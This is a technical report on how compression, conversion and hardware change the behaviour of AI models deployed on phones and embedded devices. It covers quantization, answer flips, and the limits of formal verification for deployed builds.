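# Whether AI models trained in the cloud behave as tested once they run on embedded devices

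## How a model gets from the data centre to a device

On-device AI means running a trained model on the device that uses its output, such as a phone, camera, car, medical instrument or microcontroller, instead of sending the data to a server. Developers train and evaluate most of these models in data centres, because training needs far more memory and computing power than a small device has. After evaluation, engineers shrink the model, convert it to another file format and run it with different software on a different chip.

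In this report, the *reference model* is the trained model that the developers evaluated, usually with each number stored in 16 or 32 bits. The *deployed build* is the compressed and converted version of that model, together with the *runtime*, which is the software that loads and runs it, and the chip that executes it. The *target device* is the particular hardware that a build runs on, with its sensors and system software.

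*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) gives four reasons for running a model on the device: the input does not have to cross a network, the answer comes sooner, the device works without a stable connection, and the user's data stay private.

Running AI models on devices is now common. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, counted 320 model files on a single virtual test device running Apple's iOS 26.1, including 32 for voice services, 27 for ranking search results and 22 for power management. Language models now run on devices too. Google's Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for that year's flagship phones at roughly 4 billion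 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored in 4 bits each. In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger model stays in flash storage, and only 1 to 4 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Apple trained both models on cloud TPUs, which are data-centre chips for machine learning, then optimised them for its own chips.

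### Training and evaluation

One example is NVIDIA's speech recogniser Parakeet-CTC, which an engineer moved onto a mid-range Android phone. *I-Parakeet* (Nishimura, 2026) reports what happened at nearly every step. Like any neural network, Parakeet consists mainly of *weights*, numbers fixed by training. Running it means multiplying those weights by *activations*, the intermediate numbers computed from a particular input, and adding up the results. Parakeet has 600 million weights, which take up 2.4 GB at 32 bits (4 bytes) each. Its word error rate is 3.76% on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English speech. This means it makes roughly four errors (wrong, missing or extra words) for every hundred words spoken.

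*Rethinking Machine Learning Development and Deployment for Edge Devices* (Lai and Suda, 2018) distinguishes three models in a project: the one a developer designs, the one the training software trains, and the one that runs on the device. The developer usually optimises the trained model and treats it as an approximation of the deployed one, whose accuracy is unknown during development.

### Compression

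Memory is the first obstacle. *Mobile AI is different* (2026) reports that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can rely on only about 2 GB before the system shuts it down. Parakeet, at 2.4 GB, exceeds that limit. The paper also reports that few users will download a very large model. A smaller model also moves less data for each computation, which saves time and battery.

*Pruning* removes weights or whole parts of a network that contribute little. *Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a large one. Both produce a different network, and a distilled one can have the same gaps as its training data. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) used distillation to make a phone model that describes scenes to people with low vision. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 wrote captions for 9,646 videos, and a model of about 500 million parameters learned from them.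 Stairs and kerbs were rare in the videos. A keyword count put the finished model's coverage of step changes at only 5%, which Choudhary and colleagues attribute mainly to the training data.

*Quantization* keeps the network's structure and shortens its numbers. With *b* bits a computer can represent only 2^*b* different values, so 4 bits allow sixteen. In the standard scheme, which Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, engineers choose a step size *s* and turn each weight *w* into an integer *q*:

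q = clip(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

The clip operation cuts off anything beyond the ends of the range, here −8 and 7. The device stores the integers and a shared step size, and *s* × *q* takes the place of the original weight. (Many schemes add an offset that shifts the range.)

A single artificial neuron is enough to see the effect. Suppose it has four weights and a device raises an alarm when their weighted sum exceeds 0.25. With 4 bits and a step of 0.1:

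| Weight | Stored integer | Rounded weight | Input | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.28** | **0.20** |

Rounding moved no weight by more than 0.04, yet the sum fell below the threshold, so the alarm does not sound. Most inputs would not have this effect. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, for example, the sum goes from 0.82 to 0.80 and the alarm sounds either way. Rounding reverses decisions that were already close to the threshold, and it is possible to calculate a bound on how close they have to be.

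The step size matters as much as the number of bits. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, a 4-bit grid that reached it would need a step of 1, and the other three weights would all round to zero. Nishimura had the same problem with Parakeet's activations. To choose their ranges, Nishimura ran sample recordings through the model and noted which values occurred, which is called *calibration*. After one type of layer, a few channels had scale factors more than ten thousand times the typical one, so Nishimura gave those outputs 16 bits. Near the model's input, the largest values were 11 to 21 times the 99.9th percentile, and there Nishimura clipped the top 0.1%. In simulation, these two changes lowered the word error rate from 6.38% to 5.32%, but clipping the top 0.1% everywhere raised it to 8.03%. Two 8-bit versions of the same model can therefore behave differently, depending on where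 values are clipped and which outputs are given more bits.

Nishimura's method is a form of *post-training quantization*, in which the engineer rounds the weights after training, using some calibration data. *Quantization-aware training* includes the rounding in training itself. As Song and colleagues describe it, the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of every weight but computes its outputs with the rounded copy, so the error used to adjust the weights already includes the effect of rounding. Tiny changes to the original weight don't change the rounded copy, however, so the program has no direction in which to adjust the weight. The common remedy is to treat rounding as if it left the weight unchanged, but only when calculating adjustments.

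In the example above, such training could change the last weight from 0.04 to 0.06. That rounds to 0.1, so the rounded sum rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the alarm sounds again.

Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* (June 2026) reports higher quality from quantization-aware training than from post-training quantization, and Apple (2025) used the method to reduce an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters to 2 bits. The method requires extra training and produces new weights, so an earlier evaluation of the original model does not automatically apply to the new one. The rounding simulated during training also does not cover everything the chip does. Song and colleagues note that the hardware register in which a chip adds up products can overflow even when the simulation is accurate.

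Google's format for phones stores some parts of the model at 2-bit precision and others at higher precision. It also fixes the scales for the activations in advance, so the phone doesn't have to calculate them for each input. In this format, the smallest Gemma 4 model fits in 1 GB. But because the scales are fixed, an unusual input may produce values outside the range expected from training, and the chip will clip them.

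*Announcing Bonsai 27B* (PrismML, 2026) describes an extreme case of compression. The company started with a 27-billion-parameter model that takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. It reduced every weight in the language network to +1 or −1, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights, which brought the size down to 3.9 GB. This fits on an iPhone 17 Pro because, by PrismML's estimate, an app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use about 6 GB.

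By PrismML's own figures, the phone version of the model averages 76.1 over 15 benchmarks, about 90% of the full-precision model's 85.0. Mathematics drops only from 95.3 to 91.7, but vision drops from 72.6 to 59.6 and tool use (operating other software) from 80.0 to 66.0. PrismML says tool use stays within a few points of full precision. That is a fair description of its 5.9 GB laptop version, which scores 74.0, but it understates the phone version's 14-point loss.

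### Conversion and compilation

*Conversion* translates the trained model into the file format and operations that the device's software accepts. Lai and Suda note that the device may lack an operation that the training software offers, or may carry it out differently. Parakeet uses a curved function, Swish, that had no integer version, so Nishimura approximated its curved part with a piece of a parabola. With everything else held fixed, the simulated word error rate ranged from 5.32% to 5.95% depending on how the parabola was fitted.

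Developers also rewrite models to make them faster. *Mobile AI is different* lists several such changes, such as replacing one kind of layer with a mathematically equivalent kind that suits the chip better. The two versions may still round their intermediate results differently. Conversion can also introduce ordinary programming errors.

*Compilation* turns the converted model into instructions for one kind of chip. On phones that chip is often a neural processing unit (NPU), which does neural-network arithmetic quickly and with little power. *EdgeFlow* (2026) describes the process for Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, one of the most common in Android phones. The compiler fuses neighbouring operations, schedules the loops and reorders the weights to match the chip's memory. The NPU in Nishimura's phone also needs inputs of a fixed size, so Nishimura compiled Parakeet separately for several lengths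 of audio, from 3 to 35 seconds, and padded each recording with silence to the next length. The silence added 23% to the audio frames the model had to process.

Some of this work happens on the user's device. Phone hardware varies so much that runtimes such as Apple's Core ML and Google's LiteRT generate part of the code after the app reaches the phone, which can take over a minute for a large model. The final program may not exist until then, so developers can examine it only on the phones they have. Inspecting it is also awkward because, as Agyemang and colleagues note, Apple's compiled model format has no public decompiler.

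### Execution and sensor input

A phone can run a model on its CPU, the general-purpose processor, on its GPU, which does many similar calculations at once, or on its NPU. Nishimura's measurements, all on the same phone and the same LibriSpeech recordings, show how much can hang on this:

| Software | Processor | Weights | Arithmetic | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parakeet.cpp | CPU | 16-bit | 32-bit | 3.76% |
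| parakeet.cpp | CPU | 8-bit | 32-bit | 3.76% |
| Qualcomm's standard tools | NPU | 16-bit | 16-bit | 100% |
| Qualcomm's standard tools | NPU | 8-bit | 8-bit | 100% |
| Nishimura's redesigned version | NPU | 8-bit | 8-bit and 16-bit | 4.97% |

Storing the weights in 8 bits did not measurably harm the model's performance on the CPU, where the arithmetic still used 32 bits. When the same trained model was put through the manufacturer's standard tools and run on the NPU, it produced nothing usable. In the 16-bit case, this was probably because some early activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold. The redesigned version runs 7.5 times as fast as the 16-bit CPU version and needs 60% less memory, but scores 1.21 percentage points lower.

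The phone's error rate of 4.97% was lower than the 5.32% Nishimura's simulation had predicted, because the phone's NPU looks up part of the Swish function in a built-in table instead of using the parabola. The simulation left out this detail of the chip, and another omitted detail could make the error rate higher than predicted. A difference of a third of a point in either direction is much easier to miss than an error rate of 100%.

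It is not always obvious which processor is running a model. Shahir (2026), in *How Weight Encoding Affects Language Model Placement and Performance*, tested small language models on a Mac with Apple's M1 chip, using settings that let them run on the Neural Engine (Apple's NPU) or fall back to the CPU. A 16-bit model with 28 million parameters ran entirely on the CPU. Its 8-bit counterpart used the Neural Engine and took about half the time. A larger 16-bit model also used the Neural Engine, so bit width alone did not determine which processor was used. All the outputs closely matched those of the training software, and the change of processor affected little besides speed. The Parakeet results are a reason not to assume that this will always be so. Pitchai Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, lists silent fallback to the CPU among the problems that industrial teams often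 discover late.

Before any of this, a sensor has to supply the input. A camera's image signal processor corrects colours and lens distortion and removes noise, and the phone then usually compresses the picture. Cidon and colleagues note that manufacturers often buy these processors from other firms, so phones with similar cameras can produce different pictures. Pitchai Muthu notes that audio drivers may also alter the input, by clipping loud passages or converting the sampling rate without notice. Benchmarks normally bypass the device's sensor and this processing. Parakeet's error rates, for example, were measured on finished LibriSpeech recordings rather than on sound from the phone's microphone.

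### Flips, net shift and instability

After so many changes, developers should repeat the evaluation on the deployed build, but they do not always do so. Choudhary and colleagues compressed their scene-describing model to 442 MB, with most of its language part in 4 bits and the attention layers in 5, and ran it on the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy A55, where it took 27 seconds per image. Their table of phone results gives speed and memory use for this final version. Under description quality, it has "same weights" instead of a score, even though quantization changed the weights.

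Accuracy on a repeated test may still hide many changed answers. Suppose a reference model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The deployed build gets 50 of those 800 wrong, but correctly answers 50 questions that the reference model got wrong. Accuracy is 80% both times, although 100 answers (10%) have changed. A *flip* is a test item on which the deployed build gives a different answer from the reference model. The *net shift* is the change in an overall rate after flips in opposite directions cancel, which is zero in this example.

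The word "flips" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which used it more narrowly, counting only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the totals on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%.

They also explained why the two directions tend to balance, even though a model usually starts with more right answers than wrong ones. When a model is wrong, its first choice tends to be only slightly ahead of its second, so rounding changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 5.0% of the correct answers on a knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones, and a fair share of the incorrect answers that changed became correct.

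Real comparisons look much like the invented one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two 4-bit builds of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. From one build to the other, 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy differed by 0.58 points. In published test results, Singh also found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline. In 128 of these, the two models got different questions right.

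Any overall rate, including how often a chat model behaves safely, can stay the same while individual results change. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), 8-bit builds changed the judged label of 3 to 10% of the replies, but the overall rate did not change. Chat models often pick their words partly at random, and under that setting two runs of identical 16-bit weights disagreed on 15.1% of the prompts for one model and 18.9% for another. Only disagreement beyond that level can count as an effect of compression.

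Whether flips matter when overall accuracy is unchanged depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the test. Unchanged accuracy is less reassuring to someone whose safety depends on a particular alarm, or to a developer who checked specific cases on the reference model and assumed the results would hold.

Cidon and colleagues defined *instability* as the share of inputs that the same model gets right on at least one device and wrong on at least one other. If four phones label a photograph of a backpack correctly and a fifth labels it a pillow, the photograph counts as unstable. If all five are wrong, it does not count, even when their wrong answers differ. Five phones can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many pictures.

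Evaluating a model in the data centre does not establish whether the device is running the same model, whether the model behaves there as it did in the test, or whether it will still do so years later, when the software, sensors and surroundings have changed.

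## What a proof about the trained model says about the version on the device

Repeating a test on the device covers only the inputs in the test. *Formal verification* tries to prove mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a chosen region. For classifiers, one such property is robustness. For example, the region might contain every picture that can be made from a correctly labeled handwritten 7 by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, up to a fixed limit. The network is robust there if it labels all of these pictures 7. Testing them all is infeasible, because even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image could take only three values, there would be about 10^374 pictures.

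A *verifier* is a program that looks for such a proof. One common technique, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each neuron could take. If the lowest possible score for "7" is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the method may have overestimated them.

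A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is *complete* if it also confirms every case in which the property holds. An unsound verifier is worse than an incomplete one because it can approve a dangerous network, rather than just fail to approve some good ones.

A proof also holds only for the range of inputs it covers, so a proof about small changes in pixel values does not apply to a camera whose image processor changes the picture by more than the proof allows.

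### Two verification problems

Verifiers normally treat the network as a formula with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that this is the wrong thing to verify, because no device computes that formula. The paper uses *f*(*x*) for the exact mathematical network and *r*(*x*; *E*) for what a device computes in its environment *E*, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order in which the chip adds numbers.

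To state the problem compactly, they let the network output differences between scores: the score of the original label minus the score of each other label. The label stays the same as long as none of these differences is negative. For an original input *x\**, with *D*(*x\**) as the region around it, the usual verification problem is to prove:

for every *x* in *D*(*x\**): *f*(*x*) ≥ 0

The problem for the deployed network is to prove:

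for every *x* in *D_E*(*x\**) and every *z* in *r*(*x*; *E*): *z* ≥ 0

Here *D_E*(*x\**) contains only the inputs that the device's number format can represent. The output *r*(*x*; *E*) is a set, because a chip that does many additions in parallel may do them in a different order each time and get slightly different results. The proof has to cover every possible result.

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it is sound for the first problem and *practically sound* if it is sound for the second. Szász and colleagues prove, using only addition, that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

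### Why the order of additions matters

Floating-point numbers, the usual format for training, keep a limited number of significant digits. In the 64-bit format, 2^53 is the point at which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows to 2, so the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1. If it rounds down, as in the example Szász and colleagues give, then:

- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

The order of operations can change a computed result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel first. Precision can also change the result, since the first calculation gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

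Suppose a verifier adds in the second order. No step needs rounding, so its interval for the answer runs from 1 to 1. That interval is correct for *f*, whose true answer is 1, but a device that adds in the first order returns 0, which lies outside it. If the verifier had used the device's order, it would have bounded 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and its final interval, from 0 to 2, would have contained both answers.

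Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods are sound for a device with a fixed, known order of operations, provided the verifier uses the same order and number format. If the order is unknown or varies, the device's answer will fall outside the verifier's interval for some inputs and orders. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably find the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding it is computationally hard in general. Verifiers that carry formulas through the network instead of intervals have the same problem, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it.

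Trained networks seldom add 1 to 2^53, but floating-point error can still invalidate a verifier's claims about them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this for image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. They compared a verifier's claims with several standard implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The verifier had ruled out any change of label within a region around certain images. For each implementation, they found slightly altered images within such regions that the implementation labelled differently from the originals.

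Jia and Rinard had to search for these images, and their result gives no reason to expect that users will come across one by accident. But a single exception makes a claim about every input false, and people usually want such a claim because they are worried about someone searching for exceptions. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker who supplies the network can go further and build one that behaves differently in one particular environment. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least some of these networks.

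### How much margin a decision needs

Rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits causes much larger errors than the order of additions usually does, but these errors are easier to bound. Consider a single weighted sum. As Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, notes, rounding to the nearest point on a grid with step size *s* causes an error between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, as long as no number falls outside the range and gets clipped. If *w* is an original weight and *ŵ* its rounded version, the change in the sum obeys:

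|Σ *ŵx* − Σ *wx*| ≤ Σ |*ŵ* − *w*| |*x*| ≤ (*s*/2) Σ |*x*|

The right-hand side is half a step multiplied by the sum of the absolute inputs. A decision is certain to stay the same if its *margin*, its distance from the threshold, is larger than this product.

The alarm neuron from the background section had a margin of 0.03 (a sum of 0.28 against a threshold of 0.25), and its inputs add up to 7. If the step size is chosen so that the largest weight, 0.70, sits at the top of the grid, the bound depends on the number of bits as follows:

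| Bits | Step size | Largest possible change in the sum | Is a margin of 0.03 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | No |
| 7 | 0.0111 | 0.039 | No |
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.019 | Yes |

The 8-bit decision is therefore guaranteed without running the 8-bit version, whose actual sum is 0.276. The 4-bit decision is not guaranteed, and rounding did reverse it. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, the margin was 0.57 and the 4-bit bound is 0.1, so the decision for that input is guaranteed even at 4 bits.

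Details of the conversion can remove the guarantee. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, analysed a scheme that cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The error on each weight can then be almost a full step, which doubles the bound. The alarm's bound at 8 bits would be 0.039, more than the margin. If the device rounds the weights to the nearest value but also rounds the inputs, with a step size *t*, the bound grows by (*t*/2) Σ |*ŵ*|. For inputs from 0 to 3 stored as 256 evenly spaced values, that adds about 0.007 at 8 bits, and the alarm's guarantee still holds, but only narrowly. Clipping can cause an error of any size, and the formula doesn't cover it.

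*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) extends the bound to a network with many layers by replacing the original layers with rounded ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the output of one layer, and the later layers can multiply the size of that change by at most a certain factor, called a Lipschitz constant. Adding up these maximum changes gives a limit on how far the final scores can move.

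The bound on how much rounding can change the model's output can be very loose. Suppose rounding the first layer changes that layer's output by at most 0.01, and each of ten later layers can at most double a difference. Rounding the first layer then adds 0.01 × 2^10, or about 10, to the bound, even if no real input produces a difference close to that.

If such a limit is tight enough, though, a proof about the reference model can carry over to the device. Suppose that the conversion moves no score by more than ε anywhere in the region. The leading score may fall by ε and a rival may rise by ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. If a verifier proves that the gap in the reference model is more than 2ε throughout the region, the deployed build will keep the same label. An ordinary robustness proof shows only that the gap does not fall below zero, which leaves no room for rounding.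 ε also has to cover everything the conversion changed, which for the speech recogniser Parakeet would include the approximation of its Swish function.

### Proving a limit on the error

The remaining task is to find a usable ε. Li and colleagues express the greatest possible difference between two networks' outputs as a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem involving matrices, and obtain a limit that holds for every input in a given set. The same method works for pruned networks, but it needs a lot of time and memory. They note that the running time of closely related programs grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and the memory with the fourth, so doubling the number of neurons would multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

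*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) addresses the case in which both weights and activations are quantized. The task, *quantization error-bound verification*, is to determine whether the outputs of the reference and quantized models differ by less than ε for every input in a region.

QEBVerif follows the difference between the two models through their networks, layer by layer. Calculating the range of each model's output separately and subtracting would usually overstate the difference. If both outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, subtraction allows a difference of 1, even if the two models never differ by more than 0.01 on the same input. If QEBVerif's limit is still too wide to settle the question, the program turns the problem into a set of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and passes it to an exact solver.

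Zhang and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, each of which can take three values. The largest error over those nine combinations is 0.067. Rounding only the weights gives a largest error of 0.044, so a method that ignores the rounding of activations would miss about a third of the error.

For classifiers, QEBVerif checks only the score of the class that the reference model chose. Proving that the label stays the same also requires bounds on the other classes' scores, because one of them may rise enough to change the label.

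Size is the main obstacle. The networks in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 experiments had between 310 and 4,890 neurons and used 4 to 10 bits. Some recognised handwritten digits and others were for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In 2025, Szász and colleagues used a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. A small controller or a sensor model on a microcontroller could fall within this range, but a phone's language model, with billions of parameters, is far larger.

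### Verifying the deployed build directly

One could skip the comparison and prove the property for the quantized network itself. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, explain why this is necessary if no error bound is available. They report that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) constructed a network that met or violated the same requirement depending on the numerical precision, and saw such discrepancies in networks used in practice. A network proved robust could become vulnerable after quantization, so anyone who changes the number of bits needs a new proof or a proved error bound that connects the two versions.

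Exact verification of quantized networks has been slower than verification with real numbers. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With real numbers, its graph is two straight lines, which suits fast methods for linear problems. In integer arithmetic, it becomes a staircase with a flat step for every value the format can hold, and the number of steps doubles with each additional bit.

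Henzinger and colleagues asked whether the problem itself is also harder. In complexity theory, a problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means an input that violates the requirement. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of them quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably harder problems too.

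Verifying a real-valued network against linear requirements, such as "the score for *stop* must exceed the score for *go*", is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network against bit-vector requirements, which can refer to individual bits of the output, is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as the real-valued problem.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the difficulty of verifying a quantized network depends on how one poses the problem. Verification stays NP-complete with linear requirements, and it is also NP-complete with bit-vector requirements if the network is already quantized in a fixed format. One can check a suspected counterexample by running the network on it once and looking at the output.

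The problem is PSPACE-hard when its input is a full-precision network, a bit-vector requirement and a bit width written as an ordinary number. A few digits can specify an enormous width (1,000,000 takes only seven), and the proof by Henzinger and colleagues uses such widths. A phone's NPU works with formats such as 8 and 16 bits, which are fixed when the chip is made, so an engineer with a finished build faces the NP-complete case, which is in the same complexity class as the real-valued problem. These classes describe the worst case and don't predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

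Henzinger and colleagues made exact verification up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools, partly by working out in advance which variables could have only one value and by giving every other variable the fewest bits it needed. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes a training program that calculates intervals in the quantized arithmetic and adjusts the weights until the intervals are narrow enough to prove robustness. The accompanying verifier is complete and, unlike earlier solvers for quantized networks, can run on GPUs. The developer has to train for provability from the start, which Lechner and colleagues acknowledge is difficult at low precision.

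Integer arithmetic can also avoid the floating-point problem, because adding integers gives the same total in any order, provided nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantized networks as one remedy. Szász and colleagues accept that fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, can keep the rounding error within known limits and so allow practically sound verification.

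This is a good answer for builds that do all their arithmetic in integers, but many deployed builds do not. Parakeet's 8-bit CPU version, for example, still calculated in 32-bit arithmetic, so the order of additions could affect its results. Li and colleagues also leave overflow out of their analysis. They note that larger temporary registers could prevent it, but whether these are available depends on the chip. Integer arithmetic makes a build's answers repeatable, but it does not bring them any closer to the reference model's.

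### From worst cases to ordinary use

A bound that holds for every possible input may be much larger than the error on the inputs a device normally receives. In the alarm example, the 4-bit bound allowed the sum to move by 0.35, but it moved by 0.08. The bound covers the worst case, in which every weight is as far from the grid as possible and all the errors push the sum in the same direction. Usually some errors are small and some cancel out.

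The same is true across layers. Tarawneh treats the errors at different points in a network as independent and adds up their squares. In a plain network (one without shortcuts around its layers), the total effect then grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. Ten layers would amplify an error about three times as much as one layer. If each layer could double the error, ten layers could amplify it about a thousand times. Tarawneh then calculates how many bits a network needs before its accuracy falls halfway to chance. Each doubling of the depth adds half a bit or a full bit to that number, depending on how the engineer chooses the step size. In twelve of thirteen trained architectures, the predicted effect of depth agreed with the measured one within the margin of error. The theory covers a loss of accuracy too large for any developer to ship, so it does not predict which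 individual answers change at the precisions people use.

For individual answers, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) proposes a simple model. It treats the effect of quantization on a margin *m* as random noise with an average of zero and a typical size σ. A flip occurs when the noise pushes the margin past zero, with probability:

P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. A decision has a 16% chance of flipping if its margin is σ, 2.3% if it is 2σ, and about 1 in 700 if it is 3σ.

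If we treat the rounding errors as random, σ for the alarm is about 0.11 at 4 bits. The margin of 0.03 is about a quarter of that, and the formula gives a 39% chance of a flip. At 8 bits, σ is about 0.006, roughly a fifth of the margin. The rounded weights are fixed in a finished build, so the probability describes the share of many similar decisions that would change.

The formula did well on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can tell which of two is better. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula did less well on other language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit model, it predicted that 23.6% of the decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of these flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula predicts almost none. A developer who used it to decide which answers to recheck would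 have missed those flips.

Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counts flips across a whole text. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and in the simplest mode it picks the most probable. Here the margin is the difference between the logarithms of the top two probabilities. Suppose that compression shifts a margin by *d* towards zero. The choices that change are those with margins below *d*. If ρ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of choices per unit of margin, that is about ρ × *d* of them. Shifts away from zero change nothing. With shifts in both directions equally common, the estimate is:

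flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the shift) / 2

If ρ is 0.1 and the average shift is 0.2, about 1% of the choices change. Two models compressed in the same way can have different flip rates because the top options are nearly tied more often in one than in the other.

The formula assumes that compression does not systematically push margins down. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues proposed that quantization does shrink them. In Almeida Felicio's data, however, a median of 50.4% of the shifts at nearly undecided choices were downward, close to an even split. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also found that the margin mattered far more than how much error had built up inside the network.

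*Total variation* is a more convenient measure than margins, which are not always available. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives them 45%, 35% and 20%, the total variation is 5%. Almeida Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with the originals. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. The worst-case bound on the flip rate allows several times as many flips as compression actually causes.

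Published comparisons more often report KL divergence, but the same KL value can correspond to four times as many flips for one model and text as for another. When Almeida Felicio compared compression methods across different models and texts, KL gave the better score to the method with more flips in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

These estimates cover one token at a time, with both models given the same preceding text. In real use, each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so one changed token may change the rest of the reply.

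In ordinary use, quantization leaves most of a model's confident decisions unchanged. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared builds of a 27-billion-parameter model on 19,233 questions that the reference model had answered with at least 90% confidence. The two 8-bit builds changed none of these answers, one 4-bit build changed 4, and another changed 28. That would be excellent for most apps, but a proof would have to rule out all 28 changes, and a developer cannot assume that rare exceptions are harmless.

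All of this assumes that the conversion worked. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), one route to an 8-bit build changed 73% of one image classifier's answers and lowered its accuracy by 55 percentage points. For another classifier, it changed 98% of answers and lowered accuracy by 84 points. When a conversion preserved accuracy, margins helped predict which answers changed, but they did not help when the conversion was broken. A developer therefore has to run the deployed build and confirm that it broadly works before using the reference model's margins to decide which answers to check more closely.

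## Experiments on compression: accuracy and individual answers

Most evidence about compressed models comes from experiments in which researchers give the reference model and a compressed version the same questions and compare the answers. If they compare only the share of correct answers, careful compression looks nearly harmless. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* covers two models that choose answers from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit build of the larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.02 percentage points below the 16-bit original, while its file shrank from 54 GB to 17 GB. A second 4-bit format, which rounds the activations as well as the weights, lowered the score by 0.65 points for this model and 0.95 points for a 9-billion-parameter model.

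Much smaller models can keep their scores too. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports what happened to a text classifier with 421 million parameters when its weights had fewer bits. The test was 1,494 synthetic items, such as support tickets to sort by topic:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (reference) | 87.3% | – |
| 8 | 87.3% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 87.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 2.9% |
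| 4 | 85.8% | 5.5% |

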